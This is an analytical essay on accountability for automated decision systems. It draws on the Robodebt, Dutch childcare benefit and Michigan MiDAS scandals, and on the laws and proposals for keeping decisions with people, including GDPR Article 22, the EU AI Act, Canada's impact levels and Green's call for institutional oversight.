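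Catherine Holmes, the judge who led the later Royal Commission, examined how this happened. The Canberra Times' *'She failed to act'* quotes her findings on Kathryn Campbell, the top official at Human Services. Holmes concluded that Campbell knew the proposal would mislead cabinet but stayed silent because the minister wanted the proposal and the government could not make the promised savings without averaging. Campbell called the omission an oversight, but Holmes did not believe her.

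Once the scheme was running, false debts counted towards the savings just as real ones did, so the more people the department wrongly billed, the better its main indicator looked. Ministers also quoted accuracy figures. Holmes wrote that Stuart Robert, who was responsible for the scheme in 2019, defended it with "statistics which he knew could not be right", according to The Canberra Times' *Prime Minister calls robodebt scheme a 'gross betrayal and a human tragedy'*. Robert replied that he had worked hard to get the legal advice and close the scheme.

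#### Warnings from people who could not stop it

Colleen Taylor, who worked for the benefits agency, emailed Campbell in February 2017 to say that the agency was in effect stealing from its customers. Campbell testified that she had not read all of Taylor's documents and had passed them to the relevant part of the department. Taylor could see what was wrong with individual debts but had no authority over the method.

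Some claimants did get a hearing. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, and other members made similar rulings. The department accepted these losses one at a time instead of appealing to a higher level of the tribunal, where the decisions would have become public. Each successful claimant was freed from the debt, but the software kept producing the same kind of debt for other people. A low number of appeals could have reassured a manager, but the reason the department was losing them was what mattered.

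The scheme ended only after claimants took it to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded there that it had no lawful basis for the debt of one claimant, Deanna Amato. TRT World's *Australia to probe scheme that ripped $1.2B from welfare recipients* reports that the scheme affected 433,000 people. The government refunded money, cancelled debts and paid A$112 million to settle a class action, or about A$260 per person if split equally among everyone affected. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

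#### Different verdicts on the same officials

Holmes's report in 2023 named officials and described what each had done or failed to do. The government suspended Campbell without pay from a later job. In 2024 the Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Those who had already left could no longer be dismissed.

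Holmes also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). Curtis reported in *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats* that the NACC first declined to investigate because the Royal Commission had already examined their conduct and the NACC could not impose sanctions. The NACC later reversed that decision, and in March 2026 it announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). One was Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services who had intentionally misled officials at Social Services during work on the 2015 cabinet proposal, according to Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*.

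The commission cleared the other four, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister (Australian Council of Social Service, 2026). Holmes had criticised Morrison for allowing cabinet to be misled, but the anti-corruption commission blamed the departments for his failure to realise that their advice was misleading, according to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*.

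These verdicts are compatible because a person can fail to act on a warning without being corrupt. Dennis Thompson's point about oil spills applies here too. Robodebt has no single author, but Holmes could identify the person who had failed to seek legal advice after learning of a problem. For some victims this was not enough. Felicity de Somerville, whose bank account the agency had taken A$11,500 from without warning in 2017, called the decision not to refer anyone for prosecution "grossly disappointing" in a 2026 Michael West Media article of that title.

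### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and have to show later that they were entitled to it. From 2013 the tax authority, which pays the benefit, used a model trained on past cases to give applications a risk score, and staff checked the applications with the highest scores. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International criticised the model for treating the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The staff could not see why an application had scored highly, so they could hardly tell that nationality had contributed.

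The software explains only part of the scandal. Officials also investigated whole childcare agencies and treated all their customers as suspects. In 2014 they stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven, in most cases without evidence that the family had done anything wrong.

A harsh recovery rule made the consequences much worse. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers €10,000 and the parents owe the other €2,000, but they can only prove that they paid €1,500. The unproven €500 is 1/24 of the total cost, so a proportional rule would reduce the benefit by 1/24, or about €417. In such cases the tax authority demanded the whole €10,000 back. If it also decided that the parents had acted intentionally or with gross negligence, it refused them an ordinary repayment plan.

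#### A fraud team that had to pay for itself

Amnesty also described the financial target behind the checks. After a widely reported fraud by a Bulgarian gang in 2013, the government expanded its anti-fraud work and expected it to recover enough money to cover its costs. In the example, demanding €10,000 instead of €417 brings the team closer to that target, and the tax authority could report rising recoveries while families lost their homes.

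At least one person inside the tax authority saw what was wrong. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer there, wrote a memo arguing that the authority had treated the Eindhoven families wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow this advice, and parliament saw the memo only in 2020. Palmen later became the minister responsible for compensation and signed the progress report that the Dutch finance ministry published in February 2026 (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026).

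Parents could appeal, but for years the highest administrative court agreed that the law required full recovery. It changed its interpretation only in October 2019, and two years later its judges acknowledged that they had taken too long. Until that change, a family could have had written reasons, a hearing and an independent judge and still have lost everything, because the court accepted the same rule as the agency.

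The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the Eindhoven families in 2017. Persistent questions from two members of parliament and from reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL revealed the rest. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called what had happened an "unprecedented injustice".

#### Political and legal consequences

In early January 2021 prosecutors decided not to bring charges over the affair, partly because the state has immunity from prosecution for such acts and partly because they found no evidence of crimes by individual officials. The whole government resigned later that month, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the election in March and stayed in office. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data. Since one part of the state was paying another,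 the fine probably had little direct effect on the people who designed the checks.

Compensation has cost far more. The government told the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament, that by the end of 2025 it had assessed all the applications, more than 69,000 in total. Parents it recognised as victims receive at least €30,000 and have received €40,400 on average. In written answers to the Eerste Kamer (2026), the senate, it put the total so far at more than €1.7 billion and said that about 60% of victims had received the minimum. It has budgeted about €11.3 billion for the whole recovery operation.

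Some parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses. The Dutch government aims to finish paying it by the end of 2027, ten years after Palmen's memo.

### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to look for fraud. The software compared what claimants had reported with employers' records. If it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a list of questions, often to an online account the person had stopped checking after finding work. Someone who didn't reply within ten days could be recorded as guilty of fraud without any employee having looked at the case.

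The software also sometimes spread a person's earnings over a whole quarter, an averaging mistake later seen in Robodebt, so someone who had worked in January and claimed benefit in March seemed to have hidden wages. Michigan went further than Australia by treating the discrepancy as deliberate. The penalty was four times the overpayment, plus interest. On a supposed overpayment of $2,000, a claimant would owe $10,000 in repayment and penalty before interest, and the agency could take it from wages and tax refunds.

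Grant Bauserman learned in December 2014 that he owed almost $20,000. The agency took his tax refunds in 2015. He sued that September, and soon afterward the agency voided its finding against him.

#### The error rate found on review

Detroit's Metro Times reported in 2015 that the agency's income from penalties and interest rose from about $3 million to more than $69 million in just over a year. A manager could have read this as proof that the new software was catching criminals. The number of fraud findings would have supported the same conclusion.

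After claimants sued and the federal labour department objected, the state stopped making fraud findings without human involvement and reviewed its old cases. It first reviewed 22,427 findings made by the software alone and found that 20,965 (93%) were wrong. A wider review found that 85% of 40,195 automatic findings were wrong, as were 44% of 22,589 findings in which an employee had played some part.

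The error rate was lower, at 44%, among cases with some human involvement, which suggests that employees helped, although they may have handled cases in which fraud was more likely to begin with. That rate is still far too high for accusations of fraud.

The agency could have found this out in the first month, rather than after two years and a lawsuit, by investigating a random sample of 100 automatic findings. If the 93% error rate applied from the start, it would probably have found between 88 and 98 errors.

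#### What the courts decided

The first dispute was whether Bauserman and the others had sued within the six months that Michigan generally allows for claims against the state. The agency argued that they had not, but the state's Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in 2019. The judges counted from when the agency took people's money instead of from when it sent its notices. This mattered because many people discovered the system only when their tax refund was taken. Gongwer, a Michigan political news service, described the ruling as an emphatic rejection of the attempt to end the case on a technicality.

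The second dispute was about whether the claimants could get damages at all. They argued that the agency had seized their property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond, and the Michigan Court of Appeals (2019) let the claim proceed. The case then returned to the Michigan Supreme Court, where the majority held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people can seek money from the state for such a violation of its constitution. Michigan agreed to pay $20 million in October 2022.

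The agency was the defendant in the case. The rulings gave claimants a forum and some compensation, but the judges did not have to decide which official had approved automatic accusations or how much of the blame belonged to the companies that had built the software.

### Indicators that improve when a decision is wrong

Managers in all four cases had numbers, and in each case a wrongful decision could make the main one look better.

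| Case | What managers watched | Effect of a wrongful decision |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Gap between predicted and actual stay | A patient sent home on the predicted day closes the gap |
| Robodebt | Savings | A false debt counts as money saved |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Money recovered, compared with the cost of the checks | A demand for the full benefit brings in more than a fair one |
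| MiDAS | Money from penalties | A false accusation adds four times the supposed overpayment |

These cases are worse than those of the two imaginary agencies because the figures failed to show who was accountable and also gave managers a reason not to look. The evidence for nH Predict is weaker than for the other three because it depends on STAT's reporting about the targets and no court has tested it.

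People who noticed the problem usually lacked the power to solve it. Taylor and Palmen wrote to their superiors, and tribunal members cancelled debts one at a time. Those who could have stopped the systems had promised savings or recoveries that depended on keeping them running. In the three public agency cases, taxpayers eventually paid the compensation.

A fair defence of metrics is that the agencies chose bad ones. Michigan's 93% is a performance metric, and it probably did more to discredit MiDAS than any individual story. Random checks of refusals and debts would have exposed most of these faults within months, but someone has to order the checks and act on the results. Campbell's department had evidence of the problem from lawyers, complaints and tribunal rulings, yet the scheme continued for more than two years after Carney's decision.

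#### Systems that did not fail

Inquiries are a biased sample, because governments set up royal commissions to investigate disasters. The four cases can therefore show how a target helped to cause harm, but not how often targets do. Suppose 1,000 agencies use automated systems and 710 of them have savings targets. If systems fail badly at ten agencies, all of which have targets, inquiries into those failures would find a target in every case, even though only ten of the 710 agencies with targets (1.4%) had a disaster.

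Amsterdam is a rare recorded case of metrics exposing a fault early. The city developed a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications to investigate for errors or fraud. In tests on past applications, the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others, so the developers adjusted it. The city then tried it on about 1,600 new applications in 2023. This time the model was biased against Dutch nationals and women, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected official responsible for welfare, ended the project that November.

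The figures helped because the city had measured wrongful flags separately for each group, and because Groot Wassink could stop the project and was willing to do so even after the city had spent about €500,000. A council that represents welfare recipients had also opposed the model from the beginning.

In November 2025 the Australian government introduced an algorithm that decides how much home support an older person gets. Complaints rose, and within a year the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, had investigated and called the way the government introduced it "unreasonable", as Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports. Qualified assessors meet the applicants but can't override the result, even when they see that it's wrong, so Anderson recommended changing the law to let them. The government has promised an independent review for the first half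 of 2027.

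## Rules and arrangements that keep decisions with people

Australia's ombudsman recommends letting aged care assessors override an algorithm, which is one way to keep people in charge of automated decisions. Lawmakers elsewhere have tried several other rules. Some require a person to make the decision. Others require an institution to train that person, name a manager who answers for the system, or get approval before using it. An institution can comply with any of these rules and still fail a claimant, for example if the doctor required to make the decision signs it without opening the file.

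### Reserving the decision for a person

The best-known such rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the law's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

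An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can insist on human intervention, put their case and contest the decision.

The word "solely" leaves a loophole. A lender could pay someone to click on each refusal and then argue that the decision was not solely automated. Green warned in 2022 that such rules might encourage organisations to add superficial reviewers. He also pointed out that the rules do not cover the many public systems, such as risk scores for judges, in which a person already makes the final decision.

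#### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit information company. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some that she believed was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but would not disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that its customers made the actual loan decisions.

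OQ could not get the explanation from the lender either, because the lender only had the score. The German court hearing her case saw that this left a gap in her protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as an automated decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender would be required to explain it but unable to.

The Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on its score. *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, by the British law firm Bristows, adds that the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they do not invoke it. The ruling depended heavily on the facts. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a site on constitutional law, the German court had found that a low SCHUFA score led to refusal "in almost all cases". A company whose scores matter less to lenders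 might not be making decisions in this sense.

How closely lenders follow a score is therefore legally important, but a single override rate could be misleading. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for loans and 200 of them have low scores. The bank refuses 196 of those 200. It also refuses 240 of the 800 people with good scores, after a loan officer has read their applications. Overall, the bank departs from the score in 244 cases, or 24%, which looks like independent judgement. But it does so for only four of the people with low scores, or 2%. The score in effect determined the outcome for this group, and they are the ones who most need to know how SCHUFA calculated it.

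In a 2025 case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of a credit score, the court added that the explanation must cover the procedure and principles the company actually applied. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

People in OQ's position can now get an explanation from SCHUFA, which knows how the score works. But SCHUFA cannot grant the loan even if it corrects the score, so an applicant may have to persuade both SCHUFA and the lender.

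#### The proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, warned that the change might let a company call automation "necessary" for a contract simply because it had designed its service that way. For example, a lender could build an app with no loan officers and then argue that it had no other way to decide on loans.

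Member state governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, also seem to have had doubts. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early Council draft appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that the preamble of a later draft restated people's right concerning automated processing.

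The Council agreed on its position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only once Parliament has agreed on its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 applies until an agreement between the two takes effect.

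#### Meaningful involvement in British law

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but rewrote this part in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, British organisations have been free to automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits if they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. These safeguards apply if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. To judge this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it relied on profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

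An employee who only clicks through refusals should not pass this test. Britain's data protection regulator had already told organisations that a "rubber-stamped" decision still counted as automated. But the Act does not set a minimum review time or list what the reviewer must read. A 1.2-second review, the average at Cigna, would presumably fail. It is harder to say whether four minutes would be enough for a complicated file.

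Even a claimant who shows that nobody was meaningfully involved in a decision mostly gains the right to have someone review it afterwards. Green objects that such rights rely on people to act after a decision has harmed them, and that many lack the means or knowledge to do so. In the United States, patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, which supports his objection. British law now relies more on review after the decision than EU law does, because it starts by permitting automated decisions instead of prohibiting them.

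#### Doctors and coverage denials

American health insurance rules require human review only for denials. Before a Medicare Advantage insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, a doctor or another health professional with suitable expertise must review the request. Medicare's administrators told insurers in February 2024 that an algorithm's prediction of how long a patient will need care cannot by itself justify ending a stay.

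Some states have added their own rules. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a qualified clinician to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers may use AI in these reviews, but it must take account of the patient's own medical history and not rely solely on group data. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires the reviewing doctor to exercise independent judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

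Reserving only denials for clinicians makes sense, because patients do not need protection from a quick approval. But there is little sign that a clinician's involvement is enough to make denials accurate. The federal requirement already applied to the nursing facility requests of June 2024, yet insurers reversed 95% of the denials that patients or their doctors appealed. Even allowing for new documents and unusually strong cases among the appeals, that rate seems too high for clinicians to have reviewed every request carefully.

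Arizona's rule addresses the problem more directly, since a doctor who signs denials in batches is not exercising independent judgement. But to enforce the rule, a regulator would need evidence of how the doctor reached each decision, which a signature does not provide.

### Equipping the reviewer

A reviewer can exercise independent judgement only if her employer gives her the means. Two articles of the EU's AI Act address this for high-risk systems, which include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits. Article 14 requires the company that supplies a system to design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the bank or agency that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them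 the support they need.

HMRC is not subject to EU law, but its Child Benefit check is an example of what Article 26 could prevent. An agency bound by the article would have to train temporary staff to do checks like the early payroll check that HMRC dropped, or use more experienced people. But the article might not apply to a system like HMRC's, because a simple data match may not count as AI under the Act.

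These duties do not yet apply, so there is no record of whether they improve decisions. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act to delay them. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates the amendment's adoption to 29 June 2026. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* explains that the Commission had wanted a conditional timetable, but the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

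#### What the EU's data protection supervisor recommends

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published more detailed advice in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Much of the paper describes common assumptions about reviewers, each with an example of a system in which the assumption proved wrong. The paper is not a legal interpretation.

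A reviewer with the formal power to override a system may not be able to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different amounts of help. Advisers could change the result, but they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers, fearing scrutiny from above, discouraged or even prohibited changes, so an adviser who thought a result was wrong could still have been afraid to change it.

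The EDPS concludes from cases like this that if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, their employer should presume that the system is making the decisions and organise oversight accordingly. This resembles the reasoning in the SCHUFA case but applies inside a single organisation. It would also prevent an agency from avoiding safeguards just by calling its software decision support.

The EDPS wants employers to make oversight effective by giving reviewers enough time, stable working conditions and protection from punishment when they override the software. Training should include examples of the system's failures. Where time allows, reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the output. A second person can check important decisions, preferably without knowing what the first reviewer decided.

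The EDPS recommends regular outside audits of both the software and how reviewers behave. One such audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence, found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS acknowledges that the officers may have trusted a good tool or may have stopped using their own judgment.

Skitka's flight experiment supports training reviewers about automation errors, but not adding a second reviewer. But her crews worked together, so it is weak evidence about two reviewers who judge a case separately.

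The evidence on explanations is mixed, even within the EDPS paper. The paper recommends systems that can explain their decisions, but it also lists as a flawed assumption the belief that explanations improve oversight. It cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Those who received wrong recommendations with simple, limited explanations chose less accurately. An employer that follows this advice would therefore need to test whether explanations help its staff.

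#### Oregon's sign-off

Oregon's state government asks for much less in some cases. Its template for recording human review, *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), tells agencies to state what needs review, who may review it and who gives final approval. A log of reviews is optional. An existing step, such as signing a document or closing a ticket, is often enough to show that a review took place.

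For a low-risk internal use, the reviewer scans the output and checks the facts that would cause harm if they were wrong. Before releasing it, she should be willing to take responsibility for any errors.

This is reasonable for an AI summary of a meeting, because keeping a detailed log would take longer than the work itself and the sender can correct the summary. The template also identifies one person who is accountable for the result, which some much longer policies do not. Oregon requires more detailed safeguards for higher-risk uses, but the template leaves agencies to work out what those should be.

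It would be dangerous for an agency to treat a closed ticket as sufficient sign-off for a benefit refusal. The ticket shows that an employee finished a task, but not what she read or whether she could have refused the output. Cigna's doctors also completed an existing approval step. The employee would be accepting blame for a decision she might have had no real chance to change.

#### Paying for the time

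Proper review costs money, and agencies often buy software to save money. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, argue that American benefit agencies need dedicated staff with enough time to analyse and overturn automated decisions. They also want people who receive benefits to have a say in whether an agency adopts a system, because the most effective way to limit harm is to avoid using an algorithm where it is unsuitable.

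They concede that existing research does not show which kind of review works best for public benefits. Yet they state that human oversight improves outcomes. They cite Green's article to support this, although he mostly argues the opposite.

### Naming an owner

A well-equipped reviewer can correct a case, but somebody else decides how many cases she gets and what the software is for. Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, makes senior managers personally responsible for such matters. Each has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can fine that manager or ban them from such jobs for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

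In 2018, a failed computer migration at the bank TSB left many customers unable to use their accounts properly, some for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The following year, the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 after finding that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its main supplier adequately. Because Abarca had been responsible for supervising the work, the PRA could question how he had done so and did not have to prove that he caused a particular fault.

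This avoids much of the problem of many hands, because the firm has to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. It also resembles Thompson's proposal for overseers. But TSB's case involved an obvious breakdown, and a regulator might never notice a credit model that wrongly turns down a few extra customers every day.

British regulators expect senior managers to answer for AI in the areas they already run, and have not created a separate senior manager role for it. The Prudential Regulation Authority also expects banks that calculate capital requirements with their own models to give a senior manager overall responsibility for model risk. American supervisors take a looser approach in SR 26-2, which does not mention a model owner.

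Senior managers may not know how much they must understand about a system to have taken reasonable steps. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to publish guidance on this by the end of the year. This matters because so many firms rely on outside suppliers. A manager who accepts a supplier's assurances without testing them could be acting reasonably or failing in her duty, depending on what the regulator expects.

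The regime gives customers little direct help. Regulators can use a statement of responsibilities to find out whom to question, but a customer whose loan application was refused cannot require the responsible manager to reopen it. The customer has to complain to the bank and may then go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides whether the bank treated them fairly. Regulators can therefore hold an individual manager to account, while customers hold the bank to account and may win compensation without learning which manager was responsible.

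### Approval before use and the power to stop

Rules can also require an agency to show that a system is acceptable before anyone relies on it. Canada's federal government has required this since 2019 under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The agency completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four impact levels.

| Impact level | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
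|---|---|---|
| I (little or no impact) | The system | No special approval |
| II (moderate) | The system | No special approval |
| III (high) | A person | The head of the department |
| IV (very high) | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The directive focuses effort on the systems that could do the most harm and requires senior officials to approve them. An official who signed an approval cannot easily claim later that she had never heard of the system. But these requirements depend on the level assigned to each system, which is based on a questionnaire the agency answers itself.

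Canada's visa triage system was rated level II. The directive would therefore have allowed the software to make final decisions, so the system's impact level did not require the rule that only officers can refuse a visa. An applicant who had faced a long delay might have answered the assessment questions differently from IRCC, and a high enough score would have changed who had to approve the system. An independent check of the answers would strengthen this arrangement.

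The US government has a similar policy with a clearer sanction. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring, trained human overseers and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put them in place, after which they had to stop using any system that did not comply unless the agency's chief AI officer granted a waiver.

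Under a deadline of this kind, officials who do nothing should have to switch the system off, whereas usually a system keeps running until somebody proves that it is harmful. But the agency decides for itself whether AI is a "principal basis" for its decisions. An American agency that viewed its software as HMRC viewed its data match could conclude that the safeguards did not apply.

The power to stop a system also has to belong to someone who is willing to use it. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to adjust the grades that teachers had predicted for their students, which lowered the grades of about 40% of students. Ofqual had figures about the algorithm and an external advisory group, but according to the EDPS, the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Amsterdam also had figures and expert advice about its Smart Check project, but there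 the elected official responsible for welfare could end the project, and he did so when the trial went badly.

### Green's case for institutional oversight

Green argues that governments should worry less about the reviewer and more about the people who choose the system. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms: 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about American risk scores.

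Twenty of the policies restricted decisions made solely by software. Another fourteen emphasised that staff could use their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defined the term precisely, but together they suggested that reviewers should be able to disagree with the software, understand how it works and consider all the relevant information.

He found problems with each of these conditions. Judges can already disagree with risk scores, but doing so often makes their decisions worse or widens racial gaps. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice. Training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. People who see a risk score also tend to give risk more weight than other considerations, often without noticing.

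Some guidance goes further and treats a decision as automated if staff agree with the software too often. Green thinks this is the wrong remedy. If an algorithm is so poor that staff must override it regularly, the agency should improve it or stop using it. His point is strong when the software makes frequent mistakes but weaker for rare cases. A sound algorithm may still have nowhere to record that an applicant has no feet, and a reviewer who overrides it once a year could be doing her job properly.

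#### How a reviewer can protect the people above her

Green also argues that reviewers make it easier for institutions to defend bad systems. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, when sentencing offenders, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld defendant Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial court said it would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this circular, because the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and judges have no reason to look at it if it is not allowed to change any.

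In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a mistaken match by facial recognition software. The companies behind the software blamed the investigators, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" work. The chief had himself said the software was wrong 96% of the time. Detectives should have checked the match, but the chief and the suppliers had chosen to give them such an unreliable tool. Although the error rate was public, the blame still went to the investigators, who had the least control over the system.

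#### Justification and public approval

The first stage of Green's two-stage alternative requires an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision. Green would rule out some uses altogether, such as facial recognition by police, because he thinks better accuracy could not make them just. For other uses, whether an algorithm is appropriate depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

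| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only people decide |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people decide | Only people decide |

An agency could let people use the algorithm in the two cells where they "mainly or only" decide, if rigorous research showed that it helped. An algorithm counts as trustworthy if the agency has tested its accuracy and fairness for the task, and outsiders can inspect the code, the data and how the developers built it. More serious decisions require stronger evidence.

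If the agency wants people and software to work together, it has to test them together, not just the software. It could start with quick online experiments with members of the public, then test its own staff before the launch and keep monitoring them afterwards. Green noted that none of the policies he reviewed required such tests in advance.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the justification. Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, under which city departments must publish a report on any new surveillance technology and get the city council's permission to use it. National agencies could instead publish their plans, invite comments and explain how they responded. The public would then know who had argued for the system and who had approved it.

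#### Cost, delay and lost accuracy

The obvious objection to Green's proposal is cost. A large ministry can afford to run experiments on its caseworkers, but a small council may have only three caseworkers. Agencies that bought the same product could save money by sharing results, but Green himself cites research showing that people's responses to an algorithm depend on local details of how an institution uses it, so one agency's results may not apply to another. He limits his proposal to high-stakes decisions, which reduces the cost but doesn't make the results easier to share.

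Delaying new software to review it can also harm people. Suppose an agency's caseworkers wrongly refuse 400 people a year, and the software would reduce this to 250. A six-month review would then lead to 75 extra wrongful refusals. But if the software turns out to be bad, wrongly refuses 1,000 people a year, and stays in use for two years before anyone stops it, skipping the review would lead to 1,200 extra. A review that reliably detects bad software therefore prevents more wrongful refusals on average than it causes if the chance of bad software is above about 6%. Michigan's MiDAS and Robodebt suggest that agencies should not assume the chance is lower, although nobody knows the true rate.

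Critics can also object that Green's approach would make decisions less accurate. He accepts evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately and consistently than officials do. Yet people would still make decisions that require discretion by default, while the agency looked for proof that the software helped them. Most of the bail judges in Angelova's study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, so keeping the decision with judges could harm defendants and the public.

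Green would answer that a bail decision involves more than predicting what a defendant will do. A judge also has to weigh the presumption of innocence and the harm of detention, which a test of predictive accuracy leaves out. The disagreement is therefore partly about what counts as a better decision. It is also about the burden of proof, because Green asks agencies to show that a new system is an improvement, while existing human procedures can continue without passing such a test. An agency that first measured its caseworkers' mistakes would at least have something to compare the software with.

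Public approval is only as good as the information behind it. Officials could mislead an elected council just as they misled Australia's cabinet about Robodebt. But under Green's plan, the agency would have had to publish its justification, and a welfare lawyer could have spotted the averaging before the first debt notice.

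## Measures designed to test accountability

Green wants agencies to test staff and software together before launch and to keep monitoring them afterwards. Accuracy, cost and speed are not enough for this, because they were identical at Agencies A and B. Regulators and researchers have therefore proposed measuring the people involved, for example by how many of the software's errors they catch and how quickly they correct mistakes.

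### Where the proposals come from

The most practical source is *Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The ICO asks organisations to log every AI decision that a reviewer overrides, with the reasons, and to set sample sizes and tolerable error rates in advance. It says reviewers should have manageable caseloads and enough independence to influence senior managers. Organisations should also have a way to re-examine decisions, for example if a "rogue" reviewer has been making bad ones. But the ICO lets each organisation decide what a manageable caseload is, so two banks could both follow the toolkit and give their reviewers very different amounts of time.

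Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, present a framework developed from a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so having a reviewer does not by itself count as effective oversight. The framework sets five preconditions: the right information is available; reviewers can notice it; they can interpret it correctly; they have the authority, skill and willingness to act; and an action is feasible at that moment.

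An institution can use the framework's template to describe its own arrangements. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, writing down the roles exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. The template was tested on paper, not in the field, and the researchers list how to evaluate oversight as an open question.

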